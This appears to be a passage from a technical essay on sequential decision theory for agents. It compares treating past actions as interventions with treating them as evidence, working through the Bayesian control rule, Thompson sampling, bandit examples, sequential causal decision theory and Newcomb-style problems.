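With more than one round, the agent cannot simply ignore its past actions. Ortega and Braun explain why with a story about a statistician. She observes the first value of a time series, updates her beliefs about the process behind it, and uses her model to simulate a second value. She would not count the simulated value as data, because it only reflects what she already believed. Then she learns that the source will use her simulated value to produce a third. The third value is real data, but she can interpret it only if she takes account of the second. She therefore has to treat the second value as an intervention, which drops its probability from her calculation but keeps the value among the conditions for the third.

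The same treatment works for any number of rounds. The factor P(aₜ | s, hₜ) now describes what an expert who knew s would do. If the agent conditions on everything, its beliefs about the hidden state are

P(s | a₁, e₁, …, aₜ, eₜ) ∝ P(s) × ∏ₖ P(aₖ | s, hₖ) × ∏ₖ P(eₖ | s, hₖ, aₖ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to", and one divides by the total over all s to make the probabilities sum to 1. If the agent treats its past actions as interventions, the first product disappears:

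P(s | do(a₁, …, aₜ), e₁, …, eₜ) ∝ P(s) × ∏ₖ P(eₖ | s, hₖ, aₖ)

The past actions still appear on the right, among the conditions for each observation. The agent needs them there to learn from their effects.

The next action is different because the agent has not taken it yet. Its factor stays in the model, and averaging over the hidden state gives

P(aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁, …, aₜ), e₁, …, eₜ) = Σₛ P(aₜ₊₁ | s, hₜ₊₁) × P(s | do(a₁, …, aₜ), e₁, …, eₜ)

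Under the Bayesian control rule, the agent draws its next action from this distribution. The action is a random variable until the agent performs it. In all later calculations, the agent treats it as an intervention that fixed the variable's value.

Partway through a plan, intervening on each past action gives an agent the same beliefs about s as intervening on the whole plan with do(π). Under do(π), the agent's policy replaces every action factor in the joint distribution. The resulting factors π(aₖ | hₖ) don't depend on s, so they cancel when the agent computes the probability of s given its history.

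Ortega and Braun also derive the rule from an optimisation problem. A designer has a suitable agent for each possible hidden state but does not know which state is true. The designer wants a single agent whose probabilities for actions and observations stay as close as possible to those of the agent designed for the true state. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the hidden states and summed over time. The best agent follows the Bayesian control rule if past actions enter this measure as interventions, but conditions on all past actions and observations if the actions enter as ordinary conditions. The proof reduces each term to a cross-entropy, −Σ p log q, where p is the probability that the causal model gives to each possible next action or observation and q is the agent's own probability for it. A cross-entropy is smallest when q equals p.

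We cannot use this proof to decide whether past actions should count as interventions, because the choice of measure already determines the answer. A better argument compares the histories that each measure averages over. The first measure averages over histories in which an agent designed for the true state s chose the actions, so those actions carry information about s. But the designer's new agent will choose its own actions without knowing s, so it will face different histories.

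The problem seldom arises in reinforcement learning, where engineers train agents by reward. According to Ortega and colleagues, these engineers usually treat an action as a label that selects a probability distribution over observations, so the action has no probability of its own and can't serve as evidence. The problem arises when a model assigns probabilities to actions and observations together, as a model built from records of other people's behaviour does.

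### Thompson sampling

The agent can carry out the Bayesian control rule more easily by drawing one hidden state at random from its current beliefs, then acting as the expert would if that state were the true one. The probability of choosing an action is then the probability of drawing each state s, multiplied by the probability that the expert for s takes that action, summed over s, which is the same sum as in the rule. Sampling is useful when there are too many hidden states to compute this sum directly.

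This procedure is called Thompson sampling, after a 1933 paper on testing two drugs. Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, describe Thompson's problem as finding out which drug is better while giving as few patients as possible the worse one. Thompson proposed assigning patients to each drug in proportion to the current probability that it is the better one. If the first drug has a 70% chance of being better, 70% of the next patients should get it. Some patients still receive the drug that looks worse, so the doctor can discover if that judgment was mistaken. An alternative, which *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) calls the greedy approach, is to average over one's beliefs and always choose the action that is best for that average. A greedy doctor could abandon the better drug for good after a few unlucky results.

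Conditioning on one's own actions defeats the purpose of this scheme. The agent randomises because it is uncertain, but if it then treats the result of its random draw as evidence, it loses its uncertainty without having learned anything.

Ortega and Braun argue that Thompson sampling, which many researchers regarded as a convenient shortcut, follows directly from probability theory and the do-operator. Their derivation assumes that the agent is unsure which policy is best and treats its past actions as interventions. The argument supports Thompson sampling for an agent that aims to behave like the right expert, but an agent that aims to maximise expected utility may do better with another method.

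### One pull in a five-armed bandit

In the prize-or-frog problem, one look inside the box settles the question. Ortega and colleagues also give an example in which evidence comes in slowly. It uses a bandit, a gambling machine with several arms, each of which pays out with its own probability. This bandit has five arms, each equally likely to be the best one. The best arm pays with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows which arm is best pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the other four with probability 0.1. The imitator knows all these numbers but not which arm is best.

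Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it conditions on the pull, the weight for arm 3 being best is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03, and the weight for each of the other four arms is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015. The weights add up to 0.09, so its belief that arm 3 is best rises from 1/5 to 1/3. If it treats the pull as an intervention, it omits the middle factor, the probability of the pull, from each product. The weights are then 0.05 for arm 3 and 0.15 for each of the others, which add up to 0.65, so its belief falls to 1/13.

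The imitator that conditions on its own pull has become more confident in arm 3 after losing on it. It will pull arm 3 again with probability 0.27, compared with 0.14 for the imitator that treats the pull as an intervention. After a win, belief in arm 3 would rise under both methods, to 9/11 with conditioning and 3/7 with intervention.

If the imitator conditions on its own pulls, it becomes more confident in the chosen arm even after a loss. The expert is six times as likely to pull a given arm when that arm is best as when another arm is. The imitator therefore treats its own pull as evidence that multiplies the odds that the chosen arm is best, relative to any one other arm, by six. A win multiplies these odds by a further three and a loss divides them by three, so they rise by a factor of 18 after a win and 2 after a loss.

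An imitator that conditions on its own pulls sometimes pulls other arms, which raises the odds it gives those arms of being the best, but this effect is too weak to correct a false belief. Suppose arm 1 is the best and the imitator is almost certain that arm 3 is. It pulls arm 3 with probability 0.6 and arm 1 with probability 0.1. Averaged over many rounds, its pulls multiply the odds of arm 3 against arm 1 by about 2.4 a round, while the payouts divide them by about 1.5. The false belief therefore grows stronger, even though the payouts are evidence against it. If the imitator treated its pulls as interventions, only the payouts would affect the odds, and the false belief would fade.

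### Twenty rounds of imitation

Ortega and colleagues print three runs of twenty rounds for each method and label the best arm as arm 1. The table counts the pulls in those runs.

| Past actions treated as | Run | Pulls of arm 1 | Most frequent arm | Pulls of arm 1 in the last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 1 | 0 | Arm 3 (19 pulls) | 0 |
| Conditions | 2 | 17 | Arm 1 (17 pulls) | 5 |
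| Conditions | 3 | 1 | Arm 2 (14 pulls) | 0 |
| Interventions | 1 | 14 | Arm 1 (14 pulls) | 5 |
| Interventions | 2 | 8 | Arm 1 (8 pulls) | 5 |
| Interventions | 3 | 12 | Arm 1 (12 pulls) | 4 |

In the first run with conditioning, the imitator never tried the best arm. Arm 3 gave a reward in 5 of 19 pulls, about the rate expected from an inferior arm, but the imitator kept pulling it. When it treated its past actions as interventions, it tried several arms in each run and then mostly pulled the best one.

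Three runs are too few to show how often conditioning leads to the wrong arm. The printed sequences also look less random than the stated probabilities imply. The expert never pulls any arm with probability above 0.6, so an imitator that samples from the model shouldn't either. Yet in the first run it pulled arm 3 in each of the last 18 rounds, and such a streak should occur less than once in 5,000 runs. The sequences may come from a less noisy version of the example. They illustrate how the two methods behave, but the odds calculation is stronger evidence that conditioning can lock in a mistake.

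In an earlier simulation with many more runs, described in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, Ortega and Braun set up two possible environments, each with an expert designed for it. Actions and observations are either 0 or 1. In one environment, the expert chooses 1 with probability 0.9, and observations are 1 with probability 0.6. In the other, the same probabilities apply to 0. Across 1,000 runs, the agent that treated its actions as interventions always came to behave like the right expert, while the agent that conditioned on its actions sometimes came to behave like the wrong one.

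The agent that treated its past actions as interventions took roughly ten times as long to settle. On average, an observation provides only 0.12 bits of evidence about which environment is the true one, while an expert's action provides about 2.5 bits. An agent that mistakes its own actions for an expert's is therefore soon convinced, but mostly by its own random choices. The agent that intervenes learns slowly because its only evidence is the observations.

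### Matching an expert and maximising utility

The Bayesian control rule combines a way of updating beliefs with a way of choosing the next action, and one can accept the first without the second. Ortega and Braun acknowledge that their rule does not in general maximise expected utility, and give an example in which it does very badly. The agent has two actions, A and B, and may be in either of two environments. In the first, it gets a reward only after taking action A k times in a row, and a single B sends it back to the start. In the second, the roles of A and B are reversed.

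An agent that maximises expected utility can try A k times. If it gets no reward, it knows that it is in the second environment and switches to B. But an agent that follows the Bayesian control rule draws one of the environments at random at every step. Until it has seen a reward or taken the same action k times in a row, it gives each environment a probability of 0.5, so it chooses A or B with equal probability. Getting k identical actions in a row by chance takes about 2ᵏ actions. For k = 10, that is about 1,000 actions instead of 10.

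The agent could avoid this by keeping each environment it draws for several steps. Ortega and Braun point out that this remedy can also fail if the required sequence keeps getting longer.

The Bayesian control rule does better on ordinary bandits. Ortega and Braun tested it against two other methods on machines with ten arms, over 1,000 runs of 1,000 pulls each. One used Gittins indices, which give the optimal solution when the prior probabilities are known and later rewards count for less. The Bayesian control rule earned significantly less than this method in the early rounds but did about as well in the long run. It needed no advance computation, while the Gittins indices took several hours to compute. The third method usually pulled the arm with the best results so far and occasionally tried one at random. It levelled off at pulling the best arm only about 60% of the time.

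In this test, the expert for each possible machine always pulls the best arm. An agent that conditioned on its own first pull would therefore have concluded with certainty that that arm was the best of the ten.

Ortega and Braun prove that an agent following the rule eventually behaves like the right expert, provided there are finitely many hypotheses and two conditions hold. The first, boundedness, limits how far the evidence can stray from its average course, so that the agent can recover from a bad start. The second, consistency, requires that if two hypotheses predict the same observations as long as the agent follows the right policy, they also recommend the same actions in the long run. Otherwise, the agent might never find out which hypothesis to follow.

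None of this weakens the case for treating past actions as interventions. An agent can remove the factors for its past actions, form its beliefs about s from the observations, and then choose the plan with the highest expected utility given those beliefs. In the example with A and B, this agent would try the same action k times.

### When the causal structure is unknown

The do-operator requires a causal model, and Ortega and colleagues stress that a different model can reverse the answer. Suppose someone puts the prize in a box only after the player has chosen, and always in the chosen box. Records of this game look the same as records of the expert's play, because in both the player opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. But now the arrow runs from a to s, so the deleted factor is P(a), and P(s = 1 | do(a = 1)) is 1. An imitator would therefore be right to be certain of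 winning.

An agent with only the records could not tell which game it was playing. It also could not apply the Bayesian control rule to a model of actions and observations that omitted s, because the model would not show that the expert's choices had a hidden cause. Ortega and colleagues conclude that to imitate an expert, one has to know the reasons behind the expert's actions. This requirement is hard to meet for systems that learn from recorded behaviour alone.

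Ortega and Braun show that an agent that is uncertain of the causal structure can treat the structure itself as a hidden state. In their example, a device has a green light and a red light, and the hypotheses that green controls red and that red controls green each have probability 0.5. The controlling light is on half the time, and the other light matches it with probability 0.75. If the agent only sees that both lights are on, it learns nothing about which controls which, because this outcome has probability 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 under either hypothesis.

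Now suppose the agent switches the green light on itself and then sees that the red light is on. If green controls red, the red light is on with probability 0.75. If red controls green, switching on green does not affect red, which is on with probability 0.5. The belief that green controls red rises to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6. The agent could learn this from the effect of its action only because it treated the action as an intervention. It still needed a list of possible structures to start with.

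### When observations reveal the hidden state

For anyone who knows s, conditioning on an action and intervening on it give the same result, so an imitator that knew where the prize was could condition on its own pick without harm. Ortega and colleagues add that the problem becomes negligible when observations contain enough information to identify the hidden state, which they say is the case in many practical tasks.

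Suppose the expert in the prize-or-frog problem slips and opens the wrong box 1% of the time. An imitator that conditions on its pick then gives itself a 99% chance of winning, while one that intervenes still puts the chance at 50%. But if they open the box and find the frog, that observation outweighs whatever they inferred from the pick, and both become certain that the prize is in the other box. Conditioning therefore only harms decisions made before the box is open, such as whether to exchange it for a sure 0.8. In the bandit example, the error persists because the payouts are too weak as evidence to outweigh what the imitator infers from its own pulls.

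### Actions that carry information

The argument for intervening on past actions depends on how the agent chose them. The imitator did not know where the prize was, and nothing about the prize influenced its pick. *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (Ortega, 2015) makes this explicit by describing an agent's experience as a game against the world, in which the world can make secret moves and the agent's moves cannot depend on them. In this account, an intervention is a bookkeeping step that keeps hidden information out of the agent's choices, whereas Pearl introduced it to describe what happens when someone manipulates a system.

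Ortega leaves open how an agent should decide whether an event was its own action or an observation, and whether the distinction is partly arbitrary. He notes that classical decision theory takes this distinction for granted. He also remarks that an action is in a sense produced by the outside world, because it comes from processes inside the agent that the agent does not directly control.

If the hidden state affects the processes that produced an agent's past action, treating that action as an intervention is inaccurate. A doctor who treats a patient because of a hunch she hasn't noticed, and later models that treatment as an intervention, ignores the fact that most of the patients she treats are severe cases. She could reasonably infer severe disease from her own action, because the patient's condition influenced her choice even though she wasn't aware of the condition.

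## Intervening only on the present choice

The doctor with the unnoticed hunch could treat her present choice as an intervention and still learn from her past ones. She would put the probability of severe disease at 0.5 while deciding whether to treat a patient, then raise it to 0.9 once she had given the treatment. Everitt and colleagues build this combination into sequential causal decision theory, their extension of CDT to an agent that acts repeatedly.

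### An agent inside its environment

In the standard model of AI research, the agent is outside its environment, which receives the agent's actions and has no other information about it. This is accurate for a chess program, but less so for a robot that has to inspect and repair itself or a program that meets copies running the same code. Everitt and colleagues therefore place the agent inside the environment. The hidden state s can include facts about the agent that it cannot access, such as an infection that affects its behaviour.

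The agent's model has the same form as the joint distribution used to evaluate whole plans, but the factors P(aₜ | s, hₜ) now describe the agent's own behaviour. This removes part of the disagreement with Ortega and colleagues, whose imitator applied an expert's factor to its own action. An imitator that picks boxes at random and models itself correctly learns nothing about the prize by conditioning on its pick, so it avoids self-delusion without the do-operator.

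Everitt and colleagues require the model to be action-positive, meaning that each available action has a probability above zero in every hidden state and after every history possible in that state. Otherwise the agent could not consider an action it was sure not to take, because conditioning on that action would mean dividing by zero.

They also assume that the agent follows a deterministic policy, so the model leaves open choices that the policy has already determined. They accept this mismatch because the model represents the agent's beliefs, and the environment might interfere with the agent's algorithm and make the agent do something it had not planned. They assume that the model is accurate in the ways that matter to the agent, because they want to study planning errors, not modelling errors. This is a substantial assumption. For example, if a policy makes an agent pet every kitten it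 meets, infected or not, its petting is not a symptom of infection.

### Working backwards from the last step

The agent has a fixed lifetime of m steps and cares about the sum of the utilities of its observations. The value of taking action aₜ after history hₜ, and following the policy π from then on, is

V(hₜ, aₜ) = Σ P(eₜ | hₜ, do(aₜ)) × [u(eₜ) + V(hₜ₊₁, π(hₜ₊₁))]

The sum runs over the possible observations eₜ, and hₜ₊₁ is the old history with aₜ and eₜ added. The value is zero after step m. The agent finds the best action at each history by dynamic programming, so its plan is time-consistent, meaning that when it reaches a later history it still prefers what it had planned to do there.

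To calculate the probability of the next observation, Everitt and colleagues expand it over the hidden state:

P(eₜ | hₜ, do(aₜ)) = Σₛ P(s | hₜ) × P(eₜ | s, hₜ, aₜ)

This is their Proposition 10. The intervention deletes only the factor for aₜ, so the agent's belief about the hidden state, P(s | hₜ), still includes the factors for its past actions. The Bayesian control rule leaves those factors out. An evidential agent would use P(s | hₜ, aₜ), which also includes the factor for the action it is considering.

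### The toxoplasmosis problem

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the appeal of CDT with a parasite that infects half the population and makes people fond of cats. Infected people pet a kitten with probability 0.8 when they get the chance, and healthy people with probability 0.2. Petting a kitten adds 1 unit of utility and having the parasite subtracts 10, but petting does not cause infection. The problem has the same structure as the smoking lesion, an older example in which smoking is a symptom of a disease and not its cause.

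Intervening on the present choice leaves the probability of infection at 0.5. Petting the kitten then has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4, and leaving it alone has −5, so the agent pets it. Under EDT, the probability of infection is 0.8 if the agent pets the kitten and 0.2 if it doesn't. The expected utilities are then −7 for petting and −2 for leaving the kitten alone, so the agent leaves it alone. The causal answer seems right to many people because petting adds 1 unit whether or not the agent is infected.

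Suppose someone remembers petting a kitten last week and does not yet know whether they are infected. A doctor offers to remove the parasite, before it does any harm, for a fee of 6 units. If the model is accurate, 80 out of every 100 people with this memory have the parasite. Without treatment, people with this memory lose an average of 8 units each, so they should pay. Someone who modeled last week's petting as an intervention would estimate the loss at 5 units and refuse. Sequential causal decision theory therefore seems to give the right answer about both the kitten and the doctor.

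The first of these answers depends on treating the infection as a hidden state. Everitt and colleagues show that any model can be rewritten to have only one possible hidden state, without changing the probability of any action or observation given the history. The causal and evidential rules then agree, because the action can't be evidence about which hidden state holds. An agent that treated illness as a chance event, with probability 80% after petting and 20% after abstaining, would leave the kitten alone under sequential causal decision theory. Everitt and colleagues consider it an open question how a modeller should decide what belongs in the hidden state and what counts as chance.

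### What Proposition 7 establishes

An agent could intervene on its next action alone or on its whole future policy. According to Proposition 7, the choice makes no difference to the probability of the next observation:

P(eₜ | hₜ, do(π)) = P(eₜ | hₜ, do(π(hₜ)))

On the left, do(π) applies from step t to the end of the agent's life. To prove the equation, we write the probability of all the remaining observations as

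Σₛ P(s | hₜ) × P(eₜ | s, hₜ, π(hₜ)) × … × P(eₘ | s, hₘ, π(hₘ))

and sum over every observation after eₜ. The probabilities of the last observation add up to 1, whatever came before it, so its factor disappears. The same then happens to the one before it, and so on, until only the factor for eₜ remains. The result is the formula in Proposition 10. An agent that conditioned on its future policy would not get this result, because its later actions could be evidence about the hidden state and so about the next observation.

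Everitt and colleagues conclude that CDT has only one natural sequential extension, because under CDT the agent "does not consider its own actions evidence at all". That is true of the action under consideration, but elsewhere in the paper they state that past actions are evidence for all of their agents. As the recursion moves forward in time, present actions become past ones. When the agent evaluates reaching hₜ₊₁, that history already contains aₜ, and the agent's belief about s at that point includes the factor for aₜ.

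Proposition 7 is correct, and it also shows that putting do(π) in place of do(aₜ) inside the recursion would change nothing. But it concerns only the next observation. It does not imply that the recursion gives a policy the same value as V(π), where one intervenes on all of the actions together and never conditions on any of them. For two steps, the recursion assigns the two observations the probability

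[Σₛ P(s) × P(e₁ | s, a₁)] × [Σₛ P(s | a₁, e₁) × P(e₂ | s, a₁, e₁, a₂)]

while intervening on both actions gives

Σₛ P(s) × P(e₁ | s, a₁) × P(e₂ | s, a₁, e₁, a₂)

The two would match if the recursion used P(s | do(a₁), e₁) instead of P(s | a₁, e₁).

### A payoff that comes one step later

A small example, which is not in the paper by Everitt and colleagues, shows how large the difference can be. Let s be 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the agent's model, the first act has probability 0.9 if s = 1 and 0.1 if s = 0. The first observation carries no information and has no utility. The second has utility 1 if s = 1 and 0 otherwise, whatever the agent does.

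Nothing the agent can do affects its payoff. But if it performs the first act, its belief in s = 1 at the second step is 0.9, so the recursion gives the act a value of 0.9. If it omits the act, both the belief and the value are 0.1. An agent that followed the recursion would give up as much as 0.8 units of payoff to perform an act that achieves nothing. If the payoff came with the first observation, both options would be worth 0.5.

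The toxoplasmosis problem changes in the same way if the agent enjoys the kitten now and falls ill one step later.

| Problem | Calculation | Perform the act | Omit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later payoff of 1 if s = 1 | Recursion | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Later payoff of 1 if s = 1 | Intervening on both steps | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kitten, with later illness | Recursion | −7 | −2 |
| Kitten, with later illness | Intervening on both steps | −4 | −5 |

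With the delay, the recursion gives the same values that EDT gave in the original problem, and the agent leaves the kitten alone. A one-step delay should not matter to a causal theory if petting still has no effect on infection. Everitt and colleagues would not have noticed this in their own three sequential examples, because in each one the model gives the first act the same probability in every hidden state, so having performed it is not evidence about that state.

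*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a later paper on learning among several agents, instead describes the causal rule as updating beliefs only on observations, not on actions, though it adopts an evidential rule for its own agents. Updating this way would make the recursion agree with V(π). But it would also treat past actions as interventions, so the person who petted a kitten last week would refuse the doctor's offer.

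### A bet on the hidden state

One can try to keep both answers by treating planned actions differently from past ones. The agent evaluates its remaining plan with do(π), so that no action in the plan counts as evidence, and conditions on each action after performing it. In the example with the later payoff, this agent values both options at 0.5 and will not pay to perform the first act.

Suppose that after the first step the agent will be offered a bet that costs 0.7 and pays 1 if s = 1. When planning, the agent values the bet at 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so it plans to decline. After it performs the first act and conditions on having done so, it values the bet at 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 and accepts, even though it has learned only that it acted as planned. The repair therefore removes the time consistency that the recursion was meant to provide.

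The agent's plan to decline the bet and its later decision to accept it cannot both be right. If the model describes the agent accurately, 90% of the agents that perform the act are in state s = 1, so accepting is profitable and the plan was a mistake. But if deliberation cuts the link between the hidden state and the act, the probability of s = 1 was 0.5 all along and the agent should have stuck to its plan.

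Other people can exploit the change of mind even if the agent foresees it. Suppose the first act also pays 0.3, and anyone who performs it can at the same time sell, for 0.6, a promise to pay 1 if s = 1. The bet at 0.7 will be offered afterwards, and the agent knows it will accept the bet if it performs the act. Using a probability of 0.5 for s = 1, it expects to gain 0.1 on the promise and lose 0.2 on the bet. Performing the act is therefore worth 0.2 with the promise and 0.1 without it, while omitting the act is worth 0. So the agent performs the act, sells the promise and later takes the bet. The payouts on the promise and the bet cancel out, leaving it with 0.3 + 0.6 − 0.7 = 0.2 in either state. It would have had 0.3 if it had performed the act and refused both deals.

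Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, uses cases with this structure to object to CDT in general. CDT ignores what an option indicates about things it does not affect, but this evidence is relevant to later decisions once the choice is made. He traces the resulting losses to the idea that agents have a special perspective on the acts they are contemplating, which lets them disregard connections that any observer could see. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, also describe a sequence of bets in which a follower of CDT is certain to lose money, and a single choice in which following CDT loses money on average.

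Such losses do not prove that EDT is right. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, describes a sequence of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT, and remarks that for almost any two theories one can find cases that favour either side. It is a more serious problem when an agent changes its mind without learning anything unexpected, because its later judgment contradicts its plan.

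### Controlling one choice at a time

A defender of CDT can reply that the agent never had the option of declining the later bet, because at the first step it controls only the first act. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2021) develops this reply to Ahmed's case Newcomb Insurance. A very reliable predictor has put $100 in an opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to also take a second box, which is empty. After choosing, but before looking inside the opaque box, the agent has to bet on whether the prediction was accurate. A bet on "accurate" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "inaccurate" wins $75 or loses $25.

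| Choice and bet | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, "accurate" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, "inaccurate" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, "accurate" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, "inaccurate" | $175 | −$25 |

By the time of the bet, the agent's own choice is strong evidence of what the predictor expected, so the agent bets on "accurate". But both plans that include this bet are inferior. Taking one box and betting on "accurate" pays $50 less than taking two boxes and betting on "inaccurate", whatever the predictor expected. Taking two boxes and betting on "accurate" pays $50 less than taking one box and betting on "inaccurate". Ahmed argues that this undermines the usual case for CDT, that an agent should not choose an act when it knows that some identifiable alternative would turn out better. He thinks that if this principle holds for single acts,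 it should also hold for sequences.

Schwarz denies that it extends to sequences. In his view, an agent should regard its future acts as it would another person's. Two people who betray each other in a prisoner's dilemma would both have done better by cooperating, but neither could bring that about alone. Likewise, an agent at the first stage cannot make itself bet on "inaccurate" later. If it could settle both choices at once, it would face a different decision, and Schwarz accepts that the correct answer might then differ.

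The reply explains how an agent can foresee a worse result and still choose rationally at each stage, but it is less helpful for evaluating policies. If later acts belong, in effect, to other people, do(π) describes a choice the agent does not have. V(π) could still guide a designer who can fix the whole policy in advance.

### Supposing that one will follow the plan

Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* also gives a condition that removes the conflict over the bet at 0.7. An agent may choose a plan only if the plan has the highest causal expected utility supposing the agent will choose it. This supposition can change the agent's beliefs about s, but those beliefs then stay fixed while the agent compares the plan with its alternatives.

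The plan to perform the first act and decline the bet fails, because an agent that supposes it will follow this plan gives s = 1 a probability of 0.9, at which the bet is worth taking. Performing the act and accepting the bet passes, as does omitting the act and declining the bet, and the agent will stick to either plan when the time comes. If performing the first act lowers the agent's utility even slightly, only omitting it and declining the bet passes, because the agent does better by omitting the act at any fixed probability of s = 1. The agent therefore never accepts a loss just to get good news.

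Schwarz proves that if a plan passes this test at the start, the rest of it still passes after the agent has carried out the first part. The proof assumes that supposing a later act does not change the agent's beliefs about its earlier acts. It also covers only sequences in which no relevant information arrives between choices, so it does not automatically extend to policies that respond to observations.

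More than one plan may pass, and a rule for choosing between them can bring back the inconsistency. Schwarz prefers the plan with the highest expected utility on the supposition that one will choose it. In his example, an agent following this rule starts on a plan to press two buttons, but prefers to stop after pressing the first. At the start, pressing both is the only plan that passes, and it pays $10. After the first press, stopping also passes, and it pays $12.

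J. Dmitri Gallow raised a harder case in the discussion of Schwarz's post. An agent picks one of three boxes and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one in a cycle. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next box and a bill for $100 in the third. However confident the agent is that it will keep its box, switching has a causal expected utility $40 higher than keeping it. The agent therefore pays $60 and, if the prediction is right, ends up with an empty box, when it could have had an empty box for free. Schwarz replied that the agent need not switch if the predictor cannot foresee how its indecision ends, but conceded that the case is worrying if she can. In *Escaping the Cycle*, a paper on the same problem, Gallow urges causalists to keep their theory despite such losses and argues that they need a better account of when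 one decision counts as part of a larger one.

### Whether the fault lies with causal decision theory

Part of the trouble is that causalists treat present and future acts differently. In *A plan-based causal decision theory*, Rothfus (2022) examines a case where this difference leads CDT to violate Jack Spencer's principle that, roughly, an agent should prefer a decision that guarantees a sum of money to one that is certain to leave it with less. Rothfus gives a version of CDT that evaluates present and future acts alike and satisfies the principle in Spencer's case, but he shows that this version still violates the principle in other cases.

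*Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) offers a broader defence, arguing that every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates is also inconsistent over time under the epistemic assumptions behind the charge against CDT. If so, the charge is no reason to single out CDT. This argument does not settle whether the agent should take the bet at 0.7, but it draws attention to the assumption that makes the bet a problem, namely that an act can be evidence about something it does not influence.

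In his dissertation, *The Logic of Planning*, Rothfus (2020) proposes that rational agents do not make this assumption about their own acts. His principle of Autonomy requires an agent to regard its acts as evidence only for what they cause. He proves that causalists who satisfy Autonomy are consistent over time, and shows how to turn causalist violations of it into inconsistencies. In the bet example, an agent that satisfied Autonomy would give the first act the same probability whether s was 0 or 1, so its belief in s = 1 would stay at 0.5 after the act and it would decline the bet as planned.

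But its past act would then no longer be evidence about the hidden state, and conditioning on it would give the same result as intervening. The doctor who knows that hunches sway her cannot adopt Autonomy just by deciding to, because her patients' condition influences what she does. Rothfus presents Autonomy as a requirement on fully rational agents, and concludes that causal and evidential decision theory recommend the same acts for them.

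## Treating one's own choices as evidence throughout

An agent that conditions on its past acts but intervenes on its present one changes its mind about the bet at 0.7 once it has performed the first act. An agent that follows EDT does not, because it already conditions on the act while deciding whether to perform it. Conditional on the first act, its probability for s = 1 is 0.9 both before and after it acts, so it plans to take the bet and then takes it.

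Richard Jeffrey set out evidential decision theory in *The Logic of Decision*, and Arif Ahmed has since defended it at length. On Ahmed's account, an agent should perform the act whose performance would be the best news to the agent. David Lewis called this "an irrational policy of managing the news". A defender can reply that the news is an accurate forecast as long as the model describes the agent correctly.

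An agent who follows EDT also avoids the mistake of inferring a treatment's effect directly from a doctor's records. The hospital manager who orders treatment for everyone learns nothing about severity from giving the order, because severity did not influence it. Conditioning on the order therefore gives the same recovery rate as do(a). The two rules differ only when the agent's own choice is correlated with something the act does not affect.

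Everitt and colleagues point out that evidential value also spares the modeller from deciding what belongs in the hidden state, because it depends only on the probabilities of actions and observations given the history.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to take that box alone.

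Everitt and colleagues let the hidden state be the content of the opaque box, which is full or empty with probability 0.5 each. The predictor errs 1% of the time, so the agent takes one box with probability 0.99 if the opaque box is full and 0.01 if it is empty. Conditioning on the choice gives

P(full | one box) = (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99

and, by the same calculation, P(full | both boxes) = 0.01. Intervening leaves the probability at 0.5 in both cases. The expected payoffs in dollars are as follows.

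| Choice | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 | 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000 |
| Both boxes | 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000 | 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1,001,000 = 501,000 |

EDT therefore recommends taking one box, while CDT recommends taking both. The causal advantage of taking both is $1,000, however likely the agent thinks it is that the million is there. The evidential advantage of taking one box depends on the predictor's accuracy, but one box has the higher expected payoff as long as her error rate is below 49.95%.

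In the model, players who take one box leave with $990,000 on average, and players who take both leave with $11,000. An evidentialist regards this comparison between two ways of choosing as decisive. A causalist replies that the players who took both boxes had worse boxes in front of them, and that each got $1,000 more than the opaque box alone would have given. Both comparisons are correct, and the dispute is over which one should guide a choice. In a 2009 survey with 931 responses, cited by Everitt and colleagues, 31.4% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

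Everitt and colleagues think problems with this structure are common, because people constantly predict one another. Employers judge whether applicants are trustworthy, and parents guess what their children intend. Someone who predicts an AI system may even have its source code.

The evidential rule also gives a stable answer in Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box and betting on "accurate" is worth $123. Taking two boxes and betting on "inaccurate" is worth −$23, because an agent that took two boxes would almost always lose that bet. The agent has no reason to change its plan between choosing boxes and placing the bet.

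### A dilemma between copies

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. In the version used in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose an AI agent plays one round against what it knows is an exact copy of itself.

If the agent conditions on its choice, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, because the copy will make the same choice. If it intervenes, the probability q that the copy cooperates stays fixed. Cooperating is then worth 2q and defecting is worth 1 + 2q, so defecting is better by 1 whatever q is.

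The evidential argument also works when the players are not exact copies. If they make the same choice with probability r, cooperating is worth 2r and defecting is worth 3 − 2r, so an evidential agent cooperates when r is above 0.75. Players can be similar because they share an origin, such as the same base model, or because they separately arrived at the same solution to a similar task.

### The next act or the whole policy

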